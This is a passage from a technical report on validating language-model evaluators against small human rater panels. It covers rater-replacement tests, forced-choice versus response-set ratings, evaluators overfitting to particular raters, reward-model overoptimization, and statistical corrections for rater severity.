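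The test is also built around the panel's consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model gives the majority's label on every item, even where the panel splits 3–2. When raters disagree a lot, the comparisons become noisy and a model is less likely to pass. They consider this useful because it may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters.

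### When each item has different raters

The alternative annotator test compares the model with each rater separately, so it does not suit a company whose raters keep changing. The test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires a shared panel. It replaces each member with the model in turn and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model they tested could pass for a human annotator on film ratings but not on political fact-checking. Because the test is for equal agreement, a model that makes the panel more consistent can also fail.

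Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, drop the need for shared raters. Their test draws a random sample of items with replacement, and three human marks for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these marks, replaces one mark per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions or so, alpha falls by less than

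$$0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

The test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10% when a model replaces one person in three. Omar and colleagues chose this value, 0.1, using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. At 0.1, the test had a less than 5% chance of accepting a model that was worse than the simulated people. It accepted better models 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200.

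Drawing more than three marks per item brought "only modest gains", and Omar and colleagues consider three the most efficient number. This makes sense because the test compares the model with one typical rater, whose quality doesn't depend on how many other raters there are. The result doesn't mean that three raters are enough for a training target. A larger pool of marks to draw from did make the results more stable, and yes/no tasks needed more items than tasks with several categories. The company should therefore use all 200 of its answers instead of the 100 or so that often suffice.

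How much a pass means depends on how well people agree. Suppose the model accepts the same share of answers as people do. In a panel of two people and the model, two of the three pairs include the model, so the panel's alpha is $(\alpha_{\text{human}} + 2\alpha_{\text{model}})/3$, where $\alpha_{\text{model}}$ is the agreement between the model and one person. To stay within the margin, the model needs

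$$\alpha_{\text{model}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.15\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}),$$

plus some extra to allow for chance. If people agree at 0.53, the model has to agree with them at 0.46 or more. If they agree at 0.20, roughly the level of the company's panel, 0.08 is enough. Below about 0.13, a model that answers at random falls within the margin. Simulations by Omar and colleagues fit this calculation, as random models began to pass only when human agreement was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, but even there the bar is low.

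They ran the test on 18 current and older models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with step-by-step prompting and in 95 when each could use its best prompting technique, though choosing the best of several attempts on the same ratings probably inflates the second figure. One dataset of small photographs had correct labels. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate on it as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on tasks with correct answers. On judgments of acceptability, where groups may want different things, a model that follows the larger group can pass while ignoring the smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group if the company knows who belongs to which.

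### When both answers are reasonable

All these tests treat a rater's mark as her opinion, but a rater who thinks an answer could reasonably be marked either acceptable or unacceptable still has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this format a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater selects every option she considers reasonable.

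Forced choices can rank judges in the wrong order when raters and judges treat borderline answers differently. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are clear cases and 40 are borderline, and the raters accept all 40 borderline answers. Judge A gets every clear case right but rejects all the borderline answers. Judge B accepts the borderline answers but gets 15 clear cases wrong. Judge A agrees with the raters' forced choices 60% of the time and Judge B 85% of the time, so a company using these scores would choose B. If the raters had given response sets, marking every verdict they considered reasonable, the company would have seen that A gave no unreasonable verdicts and B gave 15. Forced choices would have ranked the judges correctly if both had treated borderline answers as the raters did.

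Judge B might still be the right choice for a company that wants to predict what share of users would click "acceptable", because that requires an evaluator that decides doubtful cases the way users do. Judge A is clearly better for catching bad answers.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical loss may be much smaller.

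The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), includes a case study showing that the size of the loss depends on how often raters would also have accepted an answer they did not choose. The study used online comments that people had rated for toxicity by forced choice. The data had no response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed different values for the chance that a rater who did not call a comment toxic would also have considered "toxic" reasonable. They then measured how often each of five judges agreed with people on which comments to filter out.

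When the assumed chance was 20% or less, selecting judges by their agreement with the majority identified the best one. At 30%, the judge selected this way made the right decision 55% of the time, about a third less often than another judge, which was right 84% of the time. At 40%, the selected judge was right 42% of the time and another was right 100% of the time. But when the assumed chance was zero, selecting by a measure based on response sets led to a judge that was right 6% of the time instead of one that was right 61% of the time. Using response sets therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a measure that fits the evaluator's intended use.

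No analysis can recover the hidden doubts from forced choices alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove this even for raters who never make slips.

The company can remedy this at little cost by adding a third option, "could reasonably go either way", and telling raters to use it whenever they see a case for both. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, selecting judges with one rating per item and such an option worked as well as using three ratings per item without it. Going from one rating to three also helped more than changing the measure of agreement. Random rater errors had little effect on which judge came out best because they lowered every judge's agreement similarly.

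## When the evaluator learns its raters instead of the task

If the company's evaluator agrees closely with the five raters on answers it wasn't trained on, it may have learned either what makes an answer acceptable or what these five people like. The company can't find out which by testing the evaluator on more new answers marked by the same people.

### Three kinds of overfitting

An evaluator overfits when it learns patterns from its training ratings that don't hold where the company will use the evaluator. With a small panel, this can happen in three ways.

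An evaluator can memorize its raters' chance mistakes, such as the mark a tired rater gave an answer after missing a wrong date in it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a memorization problem with the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions. Labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model saw the same response up to eight times and overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single training example solved the problem.

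The evaluator can also learn the preferences of particular raters. If a rater on the panel dislikes bulleted lists, that rater will still reject them next month. An evaluator that marks lists down therefore predicts this panel's ratings better on both old and new answers, but predicts other people's ratings worse.

Finally, the evaluator can learn a preference that all the raters share but the users don't. Suppose all five raters are engineers, who accept short technical answers that most users can't follow. Replacing them with five other engineers wouldn't reveal the problem.

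The table shows which test lowers the evaluator's score in each case.

| What the evaluator has learned | New answers, same raters | New answers, new raters from the same pool | New answers, raters from the intended population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Preferences of these five raters | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Tastes the whole pool shares | No change | No change | Lower |

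Most developers hold back some items for testing, which catches memorized slips. Few hold back raters.

### A better score for a worse evaluator

The company's numbers show how a test on the same raters can favor the wrong evaluator. The residual variance in its marks was 0.15, which combines slips with stable reactions to particular answers. Suppose 0.05 of this comes from stable preferences that a model can predict from the text of the answer, and the other 0.10 comes from slips. Averaging over five raters divides both by 5, so the panel's acceptance percentage, written as a share, is

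$$a = p + \bar d + \bar e, \qquad \text{with variances } 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07.$$

Here $p$ is the true acceptance rate, $\bar d$ is the panel's average preference about this answer, and $\bar e$ is the panel's average slip. Rater severity shifts every answer equally, so it doesn't affect correlations.

Now compare two evaluators. The population evaluator gives each answer its true acceptance rate, $p$. The panel evaluator has learned these five people perfectly and gives $p + \bar d$. When the same five raters mark new answers, the correlations with their percentages are

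$$\text{panel evaluator: } \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{0.07}} = 0.85, \qquad \text{population evaluator: } \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.07}} = 0.76.$$

Five fresh raters from the same population have different preferences, so $\bar d$ no longer helps to predict their marks. It only adds variance to the panel evaluator's scores, and the correlations become

$$\text{panel evaluator: } \frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.07}} = 0.68, \qquad \text{population evaluator: } \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.07}} = 0.76.$$

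A company that chose between the two using its own panel would pick the worse one. Testing on more answers would make the company more confident in that choice.

The reversal occurs even when the evaluator learns the raters' preferences only partially. An evaluator that picks up half of each preference still beats the population evaluator with the old raters, where it correlates at 0.83, and still loses to it with fresh raters, where it correlates at 0.73.

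The usual correction for an unreliable panel may not expose the reversal. It raises an observed correlation of 0.85 to 1.12, which is impossible and would reveal a problem. But if the evaluator's other mistakes lower the observed correlation to 0.70, the corrected figure is a plausible 0.93.

The panel evaluator is still fairly good, and its scores correlate at 0.89 with the true acceptance rates. The correlation would be 0.67 for an evaluator that has perfectly learned one rater, 0.84 for three raters, 0.94 for ten and 0.97 for twenty. These figures are ceilings for a fixed panel, however many answers it marks. They depend on the assumed 0.05, which the company could estimate only by having its raters mark some answers again. Even with that estimate, a model may be unable to predict all of the stable part.

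The company can check whether an evaluator has learned its raters' preferences without hiring anyone. It trains the evaluator on marks from four of its five raters, then compares the evaluator's scores on new answers with each rater's marks separately, because averages are easier to predict. Under the same assumptions, the correlation should be about 0.53 with each of the four and 0.40 with the fifth. The company should repeat this with each rater left out in turn, since one unusual person can produce a large gap alone. Even then, the test covers only five people, and if they all work in the same office, it can't detect tastes that the office shares.

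### Early tests on new people

Well before language-model judges became common, researchers showed that models can learn patterns specific to the people who wrote a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions, each written mostly by a small number of crowdworkers. They fine-tuned BERT, the early language model that the IBM team also used, and ran three tests.

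In the first experiment, each example included a code for its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a collection of statement pairs. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be due to chance. If knowing who wrote a question helps to answer it, training can reward a model for inferring the writer from the text.

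Geva and colleagues then trained the model to recognize the five most productive writers in each collection. It recognized them well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, but every score on MNLI was below 0.5. F1 combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and a perfect score is 1.

In the last test, the model was trained on examples from some writers and tested on examples from others. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On the other two collections, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

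New writers may have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved up to 30% of one productive writer's examples into the training data, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few more examples should not have helped so much if the questions were inherently difficult. On MNLI the change was small, perhaps because it has over 400,000 examples from 380 writers, compared with about 5,500 from 84 writers for OpenBookQA.

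The people in this study wrote the questions, so they left traces in the wording that a rater who only ticks "acceptable" doesn't leave. The study therefore doesn't show how much an evaluator learns about raters from their marks alone. But its recommendation that the test data come from different people than the training data applies equally to raters.

Ouyang and colleagues directly tested whether InstructGPT's reward models generalize to new labelers. They split their labelers into five groups with about the same amount of data each, trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of labelers in their training groups and 69.6% accurate for the left-out group. An appendix seems to swap the two figures, attaching 72.4% to predictions between groups, but the main text calls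 the change for left-out labelers "a small decrease", which only fits the figures as given here.

The decrease is 2.8 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance when tested on new people. That loss is modest, but each model learned from roughly 30 of the team's 40 or so contractors, whose individual preferences would partly cancel out. A model that learned from five people would probably lose more.

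All the annotators in the split also came from one pool. OpenAI had recruited them through two vendors, kept those who did well on a screening test, trained them on the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. One screening criterion was agreement with the researchers. A left-out group therefore had much the same standards as the others, so the 69.6% is weak evidence about people outside the pool.

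Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This supports the claim that the improvement was real, but it is a weak test of whether the reward model had learned preferences specific to the original labelers. Those labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and almost any group of raters would notice a difference that large. New labelers might agree about which model is better overall but disagree with the reward model about many individual answers.

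Kohli's more recent test of predictions against withheld ratings could not settle whether the evaluator had learned the task or its raters either, because the same person may have supplied both the training ratings and the withheld ones.

### How recognizable a rater is

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured individual habits in a setting much closer to a small panel, using two datasets in which the same four people judged every item and explained each judgment. In one, VariErr, the annotators decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Kappas between pairs of annotators were only 0.31 to 0.41. The annotators also used the labels at different rates, with one choosing "neither" most often and another choosing "contradicts" most often.

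Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of the four annotators had produced a given label and explanation, then tested them on other items. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A classifier that used simple features of the writing, such as its length and use of negation, was right 50.2% of the time. One that used a numerical summary of the full text, including the item itself, was right 41.9% of the time, because the subject matter obscured the annotators' writing styles. Removing most of the item's content from the summary raised accuracy to about 57%.

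They then averaged several summaries from the same annotator so that differences in item content canceled out. Accuracy reached 96.4% when they averaged 50 summaries.

Training on many answers has a similar effect. Averaging removes independent slips but makes repeated habits clearer, because a habit shifts the marks in the same direction every time. If a company collects more marks from the same five people, its evaluator therefore learns more about their tastes as well as about the answers.

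Much of the signal in this study comes from the explanations. Five raters who give only yes/no marks reveal less about themselves, so the 96.4% figure doesn't estimate the chance that an evaluator will recognize them. The result would matter more for a company that trains a judge to imitate its raters' written reasons.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of making a language model imitate a chosen annotator. Prompting it with up to 50 of the annotator's past judgments, or with a written profile based on them, had limited and unstable effects. Fine-tuning worked better, and further training the model to prefer the chosen annotator's response to another annotator's equally valid one improved the imitation again. The models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and each fine-tuned version learned to imitate just one annotator. Training on the average of five raters dilutes each person's habits,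 but the results suggest that fine-tuned graders are at greater risk of learning those habits than prompted judges are. Developers can also use such models to represent each rater separately and correct for their differences.

### Two evaluators tuned in 2026

In *More Human, More Efficient*, Wang and Lee (2026) report that a small fine-tuned model, with 1.7 billion parameters, agrees with human raters much better than large commercial models do. They wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, based on its website, and used seven small language models to generate seven answers to each. Experts scored the answers from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, and each answer received two sets of scores. Wang and Lee then fine-tuned the model to produce these scores.

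The fine-tuned model agreed with the human scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577, compared with 0.246 for GPT-5-mini, the best commercial model. The paper's summary reports a gain of 0.23, but these two values differ by 0.33.

Part of this gain may come from memorization. To get more training data from so few answers, Wang and Lee made extra versions of their examples by rewording the instructions and reordering the question, context and answer. They split the data into training and test sets only afterward. Unless they kept all versions of an answer in the same set, the model could have been trained on one version of an answer and tested on another. It would then score well by remembering the experts' marks, including their mistakes. Without the extra versions, its alpha was at most 0.438.

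That lower figure is still well above 0.246, but it doesn't show that the small model judges answers better. A commercial model that ranks the answers as the experts do but marks more strictly gets a lower alpha, while the fine-tuned model was trained on these experts' use of the scale. The commercial models may also have been capable of higher alphas. An automatic method for improving GPT-4o's prompt lowered its alpha from 0.196 to 0.010, which suggests that something went wrong in the tuning. Wang and Lee don't report how well the two sets of human scores agree, so it is hard to say how high an alpha the task allows.

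They also report no test on other raters. The small model may have learned the rubric, or the way a few experts apply it. To find out which, they could split the data by question before making extra versions, have new experts score the test answers, and compare rankings as well as exact scores.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, were more careful to test on new items. They studied whether language models distort facts that conflict with what the models have learned. The models turned short lists of true, false or fictional facts into sentences, and a judge scored how faithful the sentences were to the list, from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors labeled 540 outputs, and the team revised the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge until its scores matched their labels better. Once the prompt was final, they labeled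 another 108 outputs and tested DeepSeek and other judges on both sets.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning items | Weighted kappa, 108 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the model the team had used to tune the prompt, did much worse on the new items. Kochelka and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which can happen with a prompt even though it has no adjustable weights. A rough 95% interval for DeepSeek's score of 0.350 runs from about 0.2 to 0.5, so the drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

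The choice of judge affected the study's conclusion. False facts appeared to lower faithfulness by 0.177 points compared with true ones when DeepSeek was the judge, but by only 0.049 with Kimi, which the team chose for its agreement and moderate cost.

Kimi's stable agreement rules out serious overfitting to the 540 items, but not to the four authors, who labeled both sets. They had discussed unclear cases, extended their guidelines as they went, and revised their scores at the end, so each output has one final label. None of them speaks Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany and one of the four languages in the study, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak to check the facts. A judge that matches them on Upper Sorbian may therefore have the same blind spots as a Czech reader. Having a few Upper Sorbian speakers score some of the new outputs would be an easy way to check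 this.

How serious this is depends on what the labels measure. If faithfulness is defined by the authors' guidelines, matching the authors' ratings is close to the goal. But fluency ratings, which the team also collected, depend much more on how the language sounds to its speakers.

### When the pool differs from the users

Fresh raters help only if they come from the right population. Suppose half of the company's users would accept a joking answer about illness 80% of the time, and the other half, who have more experience of serious illness, would accept it 40% of the time. The true acceptance rate is 60%. A panel with four people from the first group and one from the second would accept the answer by majority vote 88% of the time, while a panel with one from the first group and four from the second would accept it 46% of the time.

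If the company recruits only from the first group, it gets the higher figure every time. Its evaluator learns to rate such jokes as fine, and a new panel from the same group agrees with its ratings.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of chatbot conversations, rated for safety, that was designed to let researchers study this problem. The data include detailed demographic information about the raters and enough ratings per conversation to compare how votes are distributed within each racial or ethnic group, age group and gender. Researchers can therefore use the existing ratings to work out what label different panels would have given the same conversation.

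In most datasets, each conversation has a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", and an evaluator trained on those labels inherits the balance of opinion among the people who happened to provide them. DICES makes the choice of panel explicit, because a developer can train on one group's labels and test on another's. This is the test in the last column of the table at the start. However, demographics are only one way to divide raters, and two raters of the same age and gender may differ more about medical jokes than two raters who differ in both.

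A company that can't afford such data can at least record who its raters are. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) proposes a standard field for this and uses DICES as an example. People who later use the evaluator could then see, for example, that all five raters were engineers under 35.

Quality control can narrow the pool further. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones with different tastes. The remaining raters agree more with one another, and their ratings look more reliable, partly because their tastes resemble the researchers'.

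### Optimizing against a learned quirk

A quirk that matters little when an evaluator scores ordinary answers can become serious when another model's answers are optimized to score highly. The simplest form of this optimization is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ drafts, the evaluator scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose half of the assistant's drafts contain a bulleted list. The evaluator learned from the panel with one rater who hates lists, so it takes off 20 points for a list, while the rater population would take off 2. Apart from the effect of lists, its scores for drafts of the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If this other variation is normally distributed, the share of chosen answers that contain a list changes as follows.

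| Drafts per answer | Chosen answers with a list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 16 | 2% |

If the evaluator deducted the correct 2 points, about 42% of the answers chosen from 16 drafts would still have a list. Instead, one person's dislike has almost eliminated lists for every user, including those who asked for step-by-step instructions. The evaluator's average score rises as this happens, so the change would look like an improvement to the company.

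Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure by changing the assistant's weights instead of choosing among its drafts. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected an effect of this kind. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the labelers may have rewarded hedging in general, which the reward model then learned. To limit such effects, the researchers penalized InstructGPT for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Human ratings were poor both without this penalty and with a very strong one, so the company would need to tune the penalty.

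*AlpacaFarm* has the most detailed experiment on how errors in ratings affect optimization. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from three sources: the crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators made from prompted language models, and a single GPT-4 prompt. They randomly reversed 25% of the simulated pool's choices in the training data to imitate human inconsistency. They then optimized a 7-billion-parameter model against each reward model and measured how often annotators preferred its answers to those of a fixed older model.

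With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, answers improved at first and then got worse even as the reward continued to rise, a pattern researchers call overoptimization. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the answers kept improving.

To find the cause of the overoptimization, the team varied the number of annotators and the rate of random reversals separately. Overoptimization did not occur with thirteen annotators and no random reversals, but it did occur with a single annotator and random reversals. Of the reversal rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced it.

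This is compatible with the finding that slips average out, because the averaging is never complete. A search through as many as 1,024 drafts favors the answers that the reward model overrates most, so an error that barely affects the evaluator's average accuracy can determine which answer is chosen.

In the main comparison, the same annotators supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that rater preferences are harmless. If they all liked a certain style, the reward model learned it, the assistant produced more of it, and the annotators approved. Only judges with different tastes could have shown that the answers were getting worse. Testing the panel evaluator on its own panel has the same problem.

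The outputs suggest something like this happened. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling more than doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Longer answers can be better, but Dubois and colleagues still found invented facts and couldn't tell whether accuracy or knowledge had improved.

Length also affected the comparison with other systems. The crowdworkers slightly favored the best small model over ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9% against the same older model. Dubois and colleagues think this was because they asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. In a related test with slightly different simulated annotators and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the small model 44%.

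These models are several years old, and the amount of optimization that causes trouble will differ for current ones. Still, a company needs a stricter test for an evaluator it will train its assistant against than for one it will only use to monitor quality. It should have new raters judge the optimized answers as well as ordinary ones, because optimization leads the assistant toward answers unlike those the panel has rated.

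### When one person's standard is the goal

Everything so far assumes that the raters stand in for a larger population, which some practitioners reject. Hamel Husain's short guide *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who defines good quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyzes legal documents. The expert can take advice from others but makes the final decision.

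On this view, an evaluator that learns its rater's preferences has succeeded. If the head of customer service wants no bulleted lists, an answer with a list is wrong even if fifty other people would accept it, just as it would be if a style guide prohibited lists. The approach also avoids averaging the judgments of raters who have different ideas of a good summary, which may produce targets that favor a compromise none of them would choose.

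The same number of ratings also measures one person's opinion more reliably than the population's. With the company's variance components, one rater's single mark has a reliability of only 0.21 as a measure of the true acceptance rate, because her preferences count as error. As a measure of her own stable opinion, it has a reliability of $(0.04 + 0.05)/0.19$, or 0.47. If she marks each answer on five separate days, the reliability of the average rises to 0.82, compared with 0.57 for a panel of five who represent the population. The real difference depends on the assumed 0.05, and she may remember her earlier marks, which would make the average less reliable than calculated.

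*AlpacaFarm* also offers some support for consistency. A model trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of human comparisons with the fixed older model, while one trained on labels from the noisy pool won 43%, slightly less than the 44% before any such training. The best model trained on human preferences won 55%. However, the noisy pool differed mainly in its random reversals, so the result is better evidence for avoiding random errors than for relying on one person's taste.

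The expert makes mistakes too, and an evaluator can memorize them. The company should therefore test the evaluator on new answers that the same expert marks, with some answers repeated to measure her consistency. A drop in agreement with other raters would not be a failure. If she changes her mind about what counts as good, the company has to update the evaluator. If she leaves, the company has to decide whether her successor's standard replaces hers.

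The guide on hamel.dev makes exceptions for large organizations and companies that work across several domains or cultures, which may need several annotators and should measure their agreement. It also suggests that a company that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have too broad a product. That suggestion is reasonable for a legal tool, but less so for a general assistant, whose users ask about subjects as different as contracts and cooking.

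A single expert's ratings also can't support claims about users. If she were a typical member of the rater population, the scores of an evaluator that predicted her ratings perfectly would correlate at 0.67 with the true acceptance rates. The company could truthfully report that its answers meet her standard, but it would have to ask users before reporting that 72% of them would find the answers acceptable.

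## Correcting for rater differences and extending a small panel

Hiring more raters is the surest way to reduce one person's influence on the company's evaluator. Cheaper methods adjust the marks the company already has or add scores from language models.

### Adjusting for severity

The many-facet Rasch model, long used in educational testing, estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. For yes/no marks its simplest form is

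$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - \rho_j,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ accepts answer $i$, $\theta_i$ is the answer's quality and $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity. Suppose a rater of average severity ($\rho = 0$) would accept an answer 72% of the time. A strict rater with $\rho = 1$ would accept it 49% of the time, and a lenient one with $\rho = -1$ would accept it 87% of the time. The analyst finds the values of $\theta$ and $\rho$ that make the observed marks most probable. An answer that two out of three strict raters accept then gets a higher estimate than one that two out of three lenient raters accept.

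The company's five raters all marked the same 200 answers, so this correction can't change the order of those answers. If the same people mark two answers and both answers get four acceptances, the model estimates the same quality for both. The correction becomes useful if the company later divides new answers among its raters.

For longer scales, the model has extra terms for the difficulty of each question and for how each rater uses the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted this version to data OpenAI had published. Fifteen raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale.

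T5, an older system, had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores were misleading because stricter raters had scored some of the models.

That explanation is doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries for each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every model's average by about the same amount. A simpler statistical model with no rater terms also moved one of the two feedback-trained models up a place, so rater severity can't explain the whole change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also could not estimate a joint Rasch model, so they fit one to each source of summaries separately. Each fit has its own zero point, and the quality estimates are comparable only if those zero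 points match. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

Even a well-fitted Rasch model measures a rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all five raters are stricter than the company's users, their marks will not show it. The model also does not correct for a rater's dislike of bulleted lists, because $\rho_j$ shifts that rater's marks on all answers in the same direction.

### Why raters need to overlap

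Suppose Ana marks answers 1 to 100 and accepts 80% of them, while Ben marks answers 101 to 200 and accepts 60%. Ben may be stricter, or he may have marked worse answers. We can't tell which from the marks, because adding the same amount to Ben's severity $\rho_j$ and to the quality $\theta_i$ of every answer he marked leaves each $\theta_i - \rho_j$, and so the fit to the data, unchanged.

Now suppose Ana and Ben also mark the same 50 extra answers. If Ana accepts 40 and Ben accepts 30, then, chance aside, Ben is stricter and the two original batches were about equally good. If both accept 40, they are equally strict and Ben's original batch was worse.

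Two raters can be compared even if they haven't marked any of the same answers. If Ana and Ben mark some of the same answers, and so do Ben and Carla, the company can compare Ana with Carla through Ben, though each link adds some error. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that collecting three to five ratings per item is not enough by itself. If one group of raters marks half of the answers and another group marks the other half, the company can't put the two groups on one scale, even if every answer has five ratings.

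### One true label

The Dawid–Skene model (1979) assumes that each answer has a single true label and that each rater has two error rates, one for rejecting acceptable answers and one for accepting unacceptable ones. The procedure first estimates these error rates from the majority votes. It then uses them to recalculate the probability that each answer is acceptable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The model requires a record of which rater gave each mark, and it assumes that raters make errors independently.

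Suppose that 75% of the company's answers are truly acceptable, and that each rater accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. If four of the five raters accept an answer, the probability that it is acceptable is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.2^4 \times 0.8} = 0.99.$$

As with the weighted votes on arguments, this is wrong if the fifth rater represents a fifth of the company's users. The company could use the model to judge, for example, whether an answer cites a real source, but not to estimate acceptance rates.

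### Models with a rater input

A model can instead learn to predict each rater's marks separately. Given an answer $x$ and the identity of rater $j$, it predicts the probability $f_j(x)$ that this rater will accept the answer. Davani and colleagues (2022) used a shared network with a separate output layer for each rater. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each rater an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training and adds to its representation of the text.

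On a set of emotion labels from 82 people, the embeddings raised one model's accuracy at predicting individual labels from 63% to 70%. On a set of hate speech labels from 819 people, the best version raised it only from 75.1% to 76.7%. The second gain may be smaller because there were fewer labels per person, an average of 60 compared with 2,361 in the first set. The company has 200 marks from each rater, which is closer to the second set.

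If the company averages the predictions for its five raters, it gets what an evaluator trained on the panel's acceptance percentages would predict, so the result still reflects the panel's tastes. But separate predictions let the company change each rater's weight. Suppose the model predicts that four raters would each accept an answer with a bulleted list 80% of the time, and that the fifth, who hates lists, would accept it 5% of the time. The simple average is 65%. If only one person in fifty shares her dislike, the company can give her prediction a weight of 2%, which raises the average to 78.5%. It has to learn how common the dislike is from another source, such as a survey of users.

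Predicting a new rater's marks is harder, because the model has no output layer or embedding for her. The company needs either some of her marks or a good idea of how raters vary in the population, and five people provide little information about that variation. In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues trained and tested on the same annotators, so the gains do not show that the method works for new raters.

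*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can imitate known raters when their past judgments are included in its prompt. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of AI responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose one response or "neutral". They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. For each person and task, the team drew prompt examples from 40 judgments and tested the model on 60 others.

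With eight examples and the annotator's explanations, the recommended model matched the person's own choice 58.1% of the time on harmlessness, compared with 48.2% without examples. On helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. Across all the settings He and colleagues tried, a person's own examples worked better than another annotator's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so some of the benefit comes from learning about the individual. Accuracy barely improved beyond four examples.

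A much simpler method, always predicting a person's most frequent choice, did about as well as PersonaJudge. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The annotators disagreed with the majority on just over a fifth of items. On those items, PersonaJudge matched their choices 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. All four models in the study are now old, and newer ones may do better. For now, these results only weakly support replacing an absent rater with a simulation.

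### Language models as extra raters

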